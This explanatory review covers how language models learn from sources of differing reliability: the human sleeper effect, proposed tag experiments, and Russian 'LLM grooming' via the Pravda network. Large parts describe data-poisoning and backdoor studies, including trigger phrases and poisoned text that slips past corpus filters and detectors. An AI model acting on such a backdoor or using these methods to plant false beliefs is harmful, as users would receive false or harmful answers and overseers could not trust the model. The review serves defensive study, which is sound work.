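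*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what sounds true. Its prompts contained examples that were obviously true or false, such as a claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, instead of steadily improving. A model that infers which kind of author wrote a text could similarly trust authors whose claims only sound right.

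### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard gradient alignment and selective retrieval as compatible, but the two explanations differ in some of their predictions. Under gradient alignment, a source's record matters only while the model trains on a statement, so later changes to that record should not affect what the model has already learned. Under selective retrieval, the record affects which stored claims the model uses, so later changes should affect whether the model uses claims it learned earlier.

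Researchers could test this by adding a third stage to the tag experiment. The model would train on definitions and questions for new aliases, but the tag that was reliable before would now mark wrong definitions, and the other tag correct ones. The researchers would then ask again about the stage-two aliases, which the third stage never mentions. The table lists this and two other tests.

| Experiment | Gradient alignment alone | Selective retrieval | Inferred reliability or tag meaning |
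|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the tags' records in a third stage, then ask about stage-two aliases | Little change beyond ordinary forgetting | Answers shift towards the tag that is now reliable | Answers shift only if the model can still link each alias to its tag |
| Ask the model which tag is usually right | No better than chance | No better than chance | Better than chance |
| Put the tags on new statements about another subject, such as chemistry | Depends on whether the gradients are also aligned there | An effect only if the model stores the new statements in the same place | The preference carries over |

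No single outcome would be conclusive. For example, a model might infer reliability but be unable to report it, so chance performance on the direct question would be weak evidence against abduction. The swap is the most informative test because its result doesn't depend on what the model can report. It should use both word orders, since the probe could recover the tag in only one.

Testing latent source inference requires documents without tags. Researchers could write short documents that each make several familiar claims and one new claim about an invented subject. The familiar claims would be true in half of the documents and common falsehoods in the other half, and all the documents would share the same style. The researchers would then train a model on these documents and ask it about the new claims on their own. If the model had internalized fewer of the new claims that appeared alongside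 falsehoods, it would have inferred the source's reliability from its content and learned less from it as a result. Each new claim should appear only a few times, because heavy repetition could hide the difference, as it may have done in the experiment with famous and invented names.

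## Do models forget where they learned something, as people do?

People often remember a claim after forgetting where they heard it. Psychologists have found that a message people had reason to doubt can then become more persuasive over time, although this happens only under narrow conditions. A language model might do something similar if later training weakened its distrust of an unreliable source but left the source's claims in place. Models retain some information about when they learned something, but the trace of an individual statement is weak. There appears to be no published test of whether a model's distrust of a source fades.

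### Remembering a claim without its source

Source amnesia means remembering a claim but forgetting where it came from. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan studied it experimentally in 1984, in patients with memory disorders. Healthy people have milder versions. For example, someone may be sure that a certain food prevents colds but forget whether they heard it from a doctor or an advertisement.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) used the broader term "source monitoring" for how people work out where their memories and beliefs came from. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as whether it includes a voice or a place, and from what seems plausible, because a memory does not usually carry a label naming its source. They can therefore credit a claim to the wrong source without noticing any gap in their memory.

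Such mistakes can make a claim more believable. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of why people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, describes one explanation in which people forget that they saw a statement earlier in the experiment and assume they know it from somewhere else. This would make the statement seem better supported. If this explanation is right, repetition should increase belief more as the memory of the original source fades.

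### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in the influence of a message that people at first had reason to doubt. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, trace the idea to Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield's research on American soldiers in the Second World War. The researchers measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had watched the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. The researchers suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the suspect source sooner than the content.

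Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this explanation with articles on four subjects, which they attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first, the articles attributed to trustworthy sources were more persuasive. Their influence then declined, while the influence of the others stayed the same or rose slightly.

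Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated the size of each rise as *d*, the change in average opinion divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The rises were 0.13 for an article on cinemas, 0.14 for antihistamines, 0.28 for atomic submarines and 0.32 for a steel shortage. All four 95% confidence intervals include zero.

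Most of the readers could still name the source at the later test, so Hovland and Weiss abandoned the idea that readers had forgotten it. They proposed that the link between the source and the message weakens, so the claim comes to mind without the reason to doubt it, an idea called the dissociation hypothesis. The evidence for it was weaker than it seemed, because the recall figures combined groups that showed the effect with groups that did not.

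Psychologists distinguish two versions of the sleeper effect. In the absolute version, people who doubted a message become more persuaded by it, and their opinions shift more than those of people who never received it. In the relative version, only the gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted sources closes, usually because the trusted message loses influence faster. The relative version is weaker evidence that people have forgotten the source, since the gap would also close if they forgot both messages.

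### When the warning comes after the message

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the absolute effect. A 1973 review found it so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments that looked for conditions that would reliably produce it.

In the first 16 experiments, 478 people read short on-screen messages about invented brands or policy questions. Each experiment included messages with a discounting cue, information that gives the reader a reason to doubt the message, such as a statement that the manufacturer wrote a favourable product review. The researchers placed the cue before, beside or after the message and asked for the reader's opinion up to 20 screens later.

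These experiments contained 26 tests of the sleeper effect, and five gave a statistically significant result. The cue came after the message in four of those five. The average effect was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or beside it. These figures describe the trend across all the delays, so they are not directly comparable with those for the 1951 study.

The seventeenth experiment used a longer delay and repeated an earlier study by Gruder and colleagues. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined the main point of each paragraph. Some also read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Six weeks later, an interviewer phoned the students for what seemed to be an unrelated survey and reached 294 of the 400.

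| What the students read | Opinion straight after reading | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Article, then editor's note | Close to that of students who had not read the article | Significant rise (*d* = 0.30) |
| 300-word version, then editor's note | Close to that of students who had not read the article | Smaller rise, of borderline significance (*d* = 0.23) |
| Editor's note, then article | Moderately persuaded | Slight fall, not significant (*d* = −0.08) |
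| Article with no warning | Most persuaded | Significant fall |

Only 8.4% of the students could recall what the note had said.

The dissociation hypothesis does not explain why the order matters, because the link between a message and its source should weaken whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues instead proposed differential decay, in which the message and the warning act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different rates, and the effect of whichever comes first tends to last longer. If the warning comes last, its effect can disappear while some of the message's effect remains. If the warning comes first, people argue against the message as they read it, so the message never gains much influence.

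Suppose an article shifts opinion by 10 points and a warning shifts it back by 10. If the article's effect shrinks by 20% a week and the warning's by 50%, the net shift is 0 at the start, 3 points after one week and almost 4 after two. It then falls to less than 2 points after eight weeks. Differential decay therefore predicts that opinion will rise at short delays and fall at longer ones, and one of the computer-based experiments showed this pattern.

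*The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how people use corrected information, makes a similar argument. It assumes that readers who learn early how credible a source is will build that into their understanding of events, while readers who learn it late will store it separately. The link to the late information should then fade over time, so the researchers had participants do 45 minutes of unrelated tasks before the test.

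### What the combined evidence shows

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, including 12 of the 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues. The table shows the average change in persuasion between the immediate and delayed tests. An acceptance cue is information that gives a reader a reason to believe a message.

| Group | Change over time (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
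|---|---|---|
| Message with an acceptance cue | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| No message | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

On average, people who doubted a message became slightly more persuaded, but the opinions of people who had read no message shifted by the same amount, so the overall result is a relative sleeper effect. An absolute effect appeared only when the discounting cue came after the message and readers were willing and able to think about what they read. The researchers judged this by whether people read the message more than once, whether its subject affected them and how much they already knew about it. Under these conditions, persuasion rose by about 0.25 on average. When the cue came first, persuasion did not reliably change under any of them.

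Persuasion also rose more when the cue was a statement that the message was false (0.22) than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.02). Part of this difference reflects timing, because the statements always came after the message. When researchers named an untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was 0.09. Kumkale and Albarracín call this significant, but their confidence interval, −0.03 to 0.21, includes zero. The evidence for a sleeper effect is thus better for explicit warnings than for untrustworthy sources, which are more like an unreliable website in a training corpus.

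Two other results fit the idea that people lose track of their reason for doubt. Persuasion rose more when the cue had cancelled more of the message's influence at the start, and it rose more in studies where fewer people remembered the cue. Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge that the first result may be partly a statistical artefact. A group that happens to score low on the immediate test will tend to score higher the next time, whatever its members remember. The second result rests on only 11 sets of data.

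The evidence for the absolute effect is also narrow. The meta-analysis lists ten datasets in which the cue came last and the subject was highly relevant to the readers. Seven come from Gruder and colleagues and two from the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. Most of these used an article about the four-day week. Gruder and colleagues did not find the effect with their other article, about a traffic rule.

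Even so, the effect has become a standard explanation for why corrections wear off. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, reports that the labels help briefly but that bias returns with time. It suggests that readers still remember the story after its link to the label has weakened.

### Can a model name the origin of what it knows?

A person with source amnesia once knew, or at least encountered, the source. A model can forget a source only if training stored some trace of it. Developers usually remove web addresses from pretraining text, so the parameters may contain nothing that connects a fact to a particular site.

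*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) is an early attempt to train models to link what they learn to its source. The researchers gave every pretraining document a unique identifier, then used instruction tuning to teach the model to give an identifier with each answer. The tuning examples covered only some of the documents, and the test questions were about the others, which had appeared only in pretraining. To name the right identifier, the model needed to have stored the link between a document's content and its identifier during pretraining. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes attribution possible.

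The position of the identifier probably matters. Because of the reversal curse, a model trained with the identifier always before the text would learn to predict the text from the identifier, but not the identifier from the text, which attribution requires.

A finished chatbot can also name a source without any such training, for example by saying it learned a fact from Wikipedia. This is weak evidence that the model stored a link between the fact and its source, because it can predict that a fact of this kind usually appears in an encyclopedia. According to the source-monitoring account, people infer sources in a similar way. A test of source memory therefore needs claims whose content gives no clue to their origin, such as invented facts that researchers assign to sources at random.

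### A record of when, but hardly of which statement

The most direct evidence that models retain something about the circumstances of learning concerns time. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on six datasets in sequence, each with facts about different people, and could tell from its activations which people it had learned about first. The average activations for the six datasets lay along a line in the order of training. This line had roughly the same direction in four separate training runs with different data, which suggests that the direction existed before the fine-tuning.

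Datasets that the model had not yet trained on lay at one end of the line, and the most recent dataset lay at the other. When the researchers trained the model on an old dataset again, that dataset's average moved to the recent end. The line therefore seems to represent how recently the model trained on something. But recency can't fully explain the line, because the original order was still visible after the 30 further passes through mixed data. The researchers leave a more precise interpretation to future work.

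The researchers checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence. When they matched the early and late datasets on several such measures together, the probes still did about as well at most positions in the text. They also found the pattern in Qwen2.5 models and in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It appeared even when a model trained on each text only once. All the experiments used fine-tuning on artificial datasets, so it is not known whether the pattern arises when a model trains from scratch.

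Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing source memory. The researchers included every person in two training stages, rather than dividing the people between stages. Each stage asked different questions about a person, so one might ask for their date of birth and the other for their occupation. The researchers then tested whether probes could identify the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question.

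| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | After 30 passes through mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model trained on a person early or late | Over 90% | About 63% |
| In which stage a particular question about a person appeared | About 60% | No better than chance |

The activations thus contained much more information about when the model had learned about a person than about when it had learned a particular fact about them. Source trust depends more on information about particular facts, since reliable and unreliable sources often discuss the same person. If the same is true of sources, a model could retain rough information about which part of its training covered a subject but almost nothing about who made a particular claim about it.

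When a model learned something indicates the source only if that source's documents arrive together, as they do in synthetic document finetuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might then recognize that several planted claims arrived together. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, however, so the order of learning would reveal little about the source of an ordinary fact. After fine-tuning, the researchers' model could report the stage of training at which it learned something, but they do not claim that models use this information when they answer ordinary questions.

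### Without a discount, there is nothing to fade

A model that never discounts a poor source can't show a sleeper effect. If it learns a bad source's claims as fully as a good one's, there is no discount for later training to remove, so that training can only weaken the claims or leave them unchanged.

Much of the existing work therefore can't serve as a starting point. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, for example, neither the names in the documents nor the warnings at the top did much to reduce belief in plausible falsehoods, so a drop in belief after further training would be ordinary forgetting. The tag experiment is a better starting point because its models learned less from text with the unreliable tag, although the difference was small.

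The tag experiment also suggests that the conditions that favour a sleeper effect in people may prevent one in models. People show the effect only when the warning comes after the message. But when the tag came after the definition, the models' preference for the reliable tag was weaker or absent, so they barely took account of the source in the first place.

If a model discounts a source, the discount may or may not be able to fade separately from the claim, depending on how the model represents the discount. Under selective retrieval, later training could disrupt the learned preference but leave the stored claims intact, and the model would start to repeat claims it had ignored. Under gradient alignment, the model never learned the claims, so later training could not restore them and its belief in them should not rise. An absolute sleeper effect in a model would therefore be evidence for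 selective retrieval.

### A test for the sleeper effect in models

Researchers could look for the effect by adding a third stage to the tag experiment, in which the model trains on unrelated text that contains none of the tags or aliases. Just before this stage and at several points during it, they would ask the model who each stage-two alias refers to. They would also ask about aliases that were never defined, as a control, like people who received no message.

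The percentages of correct answers in the table are invented to show how the results might look. An answer counts as correct if it matches the definition, whichever tag the definition had.

| Outcome | Reliable tag: immediately, then later | Unreliable tag: immediately, then later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 40%, then 20% | 20%, then 10% | Both groups of claims fade and the discount survives |
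| Relative sleeper effect | 40%, then 20% | 20%, then 20% | The discount disappears, but no claim gains influence |
| Absolute sleeper effect | 40%, then 35% | 20%, then 30% | The discount fades faster than the claims |

Only the absolute effect would be clear evidence, since a gap can also close because both scores are falling towards zero. Any rise would need to be compared with the scores for aliases without definitions, because unrelated training that made the model better at answering questions in general would raise scores for every group. Similarly, opinions shifted over time even among people who had read nothing.

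The timing of the measurements also matters because the trace of a document can fade as training continues. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this by inserting one copy of a document during the training of an OLMo 2 model and comparing that model with one that did not receive the copy. Both models then trained on identical text. On average, the trace had shrunk to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

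A single measurement at the end of training would have hidden this forgetting, because documents inserted early and late left traces of about the same strength in the finished model. Late documents had lost less of their trace by then, but they must also have left a weaker one to begin with, so the two differences cancelled out. The researchers attribute this to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates during training. A test for the sleeper effect should therefore follow the same aliases over time and keep the learning rate constant during the added stage, so that changes in step size can't be mistaken for changes in belief.

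This test would also be worth running with both word orders, because the tag probe succeeded only when the alias came first. A discount that depends on source information the probe can recover would have a better chance of fading on its own, whereas in the standard order the model may have no separate record of the source to lose.

An experiment closer to the human ones would put the warning in a separate document. The model would train on untagged definitions and later on a statement that a certain group of them came from a bad source. This is a harder test because the model would have to connect the warning to claims from earlier documents. If it didn't, it would not discount the claims at first, and there would be no sleeper effect to measure.

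No published study appears to have run any version of this test on a language model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured forgetting but did not compare sources with different records. *Fresh in memory* trained a model in successive stages, but its datasets did not contradict each other and none came from an unreliable source.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that a model can have no memory of learning something. People who forget who told them something usually experienced being told, and part of that memory may return if someone mentions the place or the speaker. Training on a document slightly changes a model's parameters, but nothing in the process requires those changes to preserve a record of the document. "Amnesia" is misleading if information about the source was never stored.

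A person's memory changes over six weeks even if they never think about the subject again, but a model's parameters change only when someone trains it further. A chatbot used for a year without updates has forgotten nothing from its training. For a model, the equivalent of a delay is further training, and the effect depends on the number and size of the updates and on the text used.

The human effect was also strongest among people who thought carefully about the arguments. In pretraining, a model predicts a message's words with no separate step for evaluating the reasoning. Repetition and paraphrase strengthen a claim in a model, but they are at best roughly equivalent to a reader underlining the main points. Most of the human studies measured attitudes to questions such as the length of the working week, on which people may already have had a view, whereas the tag experiment measured whether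 a model could give the name behind a random string.

When a prompt names the source of a claim, a model does not forget the source and remember the claim, as a person might, because both stay available until the conversation ends and then disappear. The claim could enter the model's parameters without its source only if a developer later trains on that conversation, for example because the model's reply repeated the claim without saying where it came from.

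## Can false text gain trust by imitating an authority?

If models learn more from sources that have been accurate, anyone spreading a false claim has a reason to imitate such a source. Authority mimicry means giving false text the features of a trusted source so that a model internalizes it more. It is a form of data poisoning, the practice of placing text in a training corpus to change what a model says or does. Researchers have shown that poisoning can work with very little text, but the successful attacks used repetition or a special trigger phrase. Nobody appears to have tested whether imitating a trusted source makes poisoning more effective.

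### Copying, entering or earning a good reputation

Someone could copy the look of a trusted source, get false text into the source itself, or build up an accurate source of their own and then add falsehoods.

Imitating a trusted source could work because a model receives only tokens. In the tag experiment, any text that began with the reliable tag would have had the same advantage. Style may also help, since Li and colleagues' model preferred details from newspaper-style text to those from novel-style text. The main evidence against imitation comes from Slocum and colleagues' experiments, in which famous names and institutions did not make models adopt a false claim more fully. Imitation may work better in a prompt, where many models favour text labelled with a well-known outlet's name.

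*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, describes how false text can enter training data through a trusted source, Wikipedia. Datasets contain periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit can stay in a dataset after an editor has corrected the page. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

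This might matter because models in the tag experiment tended to internalize even the wrong definitions from a mostly reliable source. But an edit changes only one document, and a single document had little effect in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. Wikipedia has also become a smaller part of training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its influence may be larger than its share of documents.

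The tag experiment resembles the third approach, building a record first. Its second stage gave no evidence of whether the new definitions were true, so an invented definition with the reliable tag should have had the same advantage.

But the advantage was small, and a tag with no record seems to have done at least as well as the reliable one on some questions. If that holds more generally, an attacker would gain little by publishing years of accurate articles rather than starting a new site. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments also suggest that a good record on one subject carries over to another only if the training data contain other sources that are accurate on both.

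An attacker could also influence which sources appear reliable, because a model can judge a source's reliability only by whether it agrees with other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn in their impact statement that models "might be easily poisoned" by "consistent-seeming support" from widespread text. Websites that republish each other's stories, like those in the pro-Russian Pravda network, could create this agreement even if none of them were accurate.

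Li and colleagues' results support this concern, because unattributed biographies made their model favour whichever newspapers the biographies agreed with. However, the preference was strongest when supporting text far outnumbered opposing text, an imbalance that would be hard to achieve on a widely discussed subject.

### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text an attacker would need to poison a model. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models per setup, each with a different random seed.

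The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

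The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, an attack known as a backdoor. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without any further training. The result does not show that 250 documents can teach a model a false claim.

A trigger phrase is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the poisoned documents provide nearly all the evidence about what follows it. But a false claim about a familiar subject is contradicted by every document that states the truth, and a larger corpus contains more of those. Planting a false claim may therefore take more documents as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

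A trigger also differs from a define tag in that it works only when it appears in the prompt, whereas the define tags affected answers to questions that did not contain them. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that models trust sources.

The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

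### Planting false claims

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to planting false beliefs. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on it. In one of their four attacks, the poisoned text consisted of conversations in which an assistant always preferred one of two products or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. This attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

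The researchers then gave the models standard post-training and tested them on differently worded questions. They counted an attack as successful if a model gave the false or favoured answer a higher probability than its opposite. The effect was still measurable after post-training. One 7-billion-parameter model generated an answer in which Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

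The poisoned text came to 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of a gibberish backdoor survived post-training even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and others simulated an attack by placing false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, the same lower rate, significantly increased the risk of medical harm. This is better evidence of the danger of false text than the gibberish result, because the planted text made medical claims. However, an increase in harmful answers does not show how deeply a model internalized any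 one claim, and NYU Langone's summary does not give the size of the increase.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined comments on ordinary web pages. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text to which they had added small amounts of text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became more likely to favour that company on new questions, even when the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation.

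Instruction tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who counted an effect as persistent if they could still measure it.

None of these studies compared authoritative-looking text with ordinary text making the same claims. Zhang and colleagues' conversations and Graf and colleagues' comments did not imitate a respected publication, yet both changed the models' answers. Poisoning therefore does not require imitating an authority, although doing so might reduce the amount of text needed.

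### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before training, and Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would get through. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through standard filters, without posting anything online. The table shows the share that passed each stage.

| Stage | Share that passed |
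|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the shares gives a probability of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page reaches the corpus. That would exceed Wikipedia's share of documents, but only if someone targeted every page that accepts comments. Advertisements did not reach the corpus, because the plain text leaves out their content.

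The filters removed most of the pages but showed little sign of detecting the poison. Among pages whose comments survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters with a planted comment and 7.2% with the original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a false comment can pass because the article above it is well written, much as false text can benefit from appearing in a trusted source.

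Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A rewriting model can easily clean up text that looks broken, but a fluent false sentence has no such visible flaw to prompt its removal.

Filters that look for unusual examples have had little success at detecting poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. Most versions detected no poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them, with an F1 score of 0.378. The attack was meant to extract private data, but it escaped detection because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary text on the same subject, and this reason also applies to false claims.

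*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect training data, including versions in which the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that text that simply asserts something false contains no trigger for trigger-detection methods to find.

### Checking origins and claims

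A provenance check confirms that a document came from the source it names. For example, a developer could compare a news article in the corpus with the publisher's copy. This would prevent a fake page from receiving a real newspaper's label, which would matter most for models whose training text includes web addresses. It wouldn't help against a false claim in the genuine source, or against a site that had published accurate text for years before adding falsehoods. No published work appears to have measured how much provenance checks reduce false beliefs in trained models.

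Developers could also compare a Wikipedia snapshot with later versions of the same pages and leave out edits that editors soon reversed. That would address the weakness Carlini and colleagues described, but it would not remove errors that no editor noticed.

Cross-checking tests the claim itself. In medicine, a checker can compare a model's answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade article on the study by Alber and colleagues, calls this approach promising but does not report how many errors it catches. The checker works on the model's answers, not its training data, so it can block a false answer but does not change what the model learned.

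The reference data must be independent of the corpus. If a developer only checked whether other training documents agreed with a claim, a falsehood repeated on many sites would pass. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fear that widespread support could mislead a model in the same way.

Standard tests may not reveal that a model was trained on poisoned data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found that poisoned fine-tuning data barely changed models' scores on medical benchmarks. The poisoned data did noticeably shift the models' weights, which might offer a way to detect an attack.

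Further training on clean text can weaken poisoning, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 more updates on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they could not explain the pattern from only three comparisons. If a false claim keeps appearing on the web, though, later training text will probably repeat it, so further training could strengthen the claim instead.

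## Has propaganda written for chatbots reached their training data?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Several research groups believe its operators want language models to absorb this material, a practice they call LLM grooming. Pages from the network have reached Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training text. No published study has shown that a model learned a false claim from these pages. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots with web search, so it concerns what models read in their prompts and provides little evidence of what they learned in training.

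### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. The sites produce no original articles. Software copies material from outlets such as RT and TASS and from Telegram channels, translates it, and posts it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians.

The term "LLM grooming" comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which the US nonprofit American Sunlight Project published in February 2025. It means publishing large amounts of text online so that language models pick it up in training or through web search.

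The widely repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the same report. The researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted the articles each posted in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. Scaling the average up to all 97 sites gave about 20,000 articles every two days. The estimate is very uncertain because one site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The researchers think it is too low, since the sample missed the site for the United States, which posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

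NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, both say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but that figure is a yearly rate calculated from samples taken in January and February 2025. It also counts copies of the same article, which can appear on dozens of sites, so a developer who removes duplicates would be left with far less text.

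The network's output also varies over time. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report, describes an analysis of the network's German site by Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR. The site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, an average of more than 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

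### Why researchers think the audience is machines

The American Sunlight Project inferred that people were not the main audience, mainly because the sites serve them so badly. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap. Translation errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, which follows the Russian spelling, recur across the network. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites, half had eight subscribers or fewer. Yet Viginum had found that the operators optimized their pages for search engines, which would attract automated crawlers.

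This is a reasonable inference, but the websites may be poor simply because the operators want to save money. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other motives, which could exist alongside grooming. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that people and sites such as Wikipedia pick up their stories, or to make a claim more believable by having people see it in several places.

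The project also argues that the timing fits, because the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But a footnote in the same report puts its founding in early 2022, and NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022. If the earlier dates are right, chatbots cannot have been the original reason for building it, although the operators could have started targeting them later.

The evidence of intent is more direct for a different Russian organization, the Social Design Agency. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian news report, describes 73 leaked documents that Bloomberg analysed. They include a plan to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan shows that some propagandists hope to influence chatbots, but not that they have succeeded. *LLMs grooming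 or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test a few weeks later and reached a much less alarming conclusion.

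| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published in March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each presented in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked four times per chatbot in Britain and in Switzerland |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
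| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often they linked to it. Much of the difference in repetition rates probably comes from the prompts and the scoring.

NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The headline figure combines all three, so a third of the answers came from prompts of the third kind. One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. When Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots whether he had banned it, none of the answers linked to the Pravda network.

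NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts.

The date may also have mattered. NewsGuard's report had refuted the five claims that Alyukov and colleagues took from it, so by late April a chatbot that searched the web could find at least one reliable source on them.

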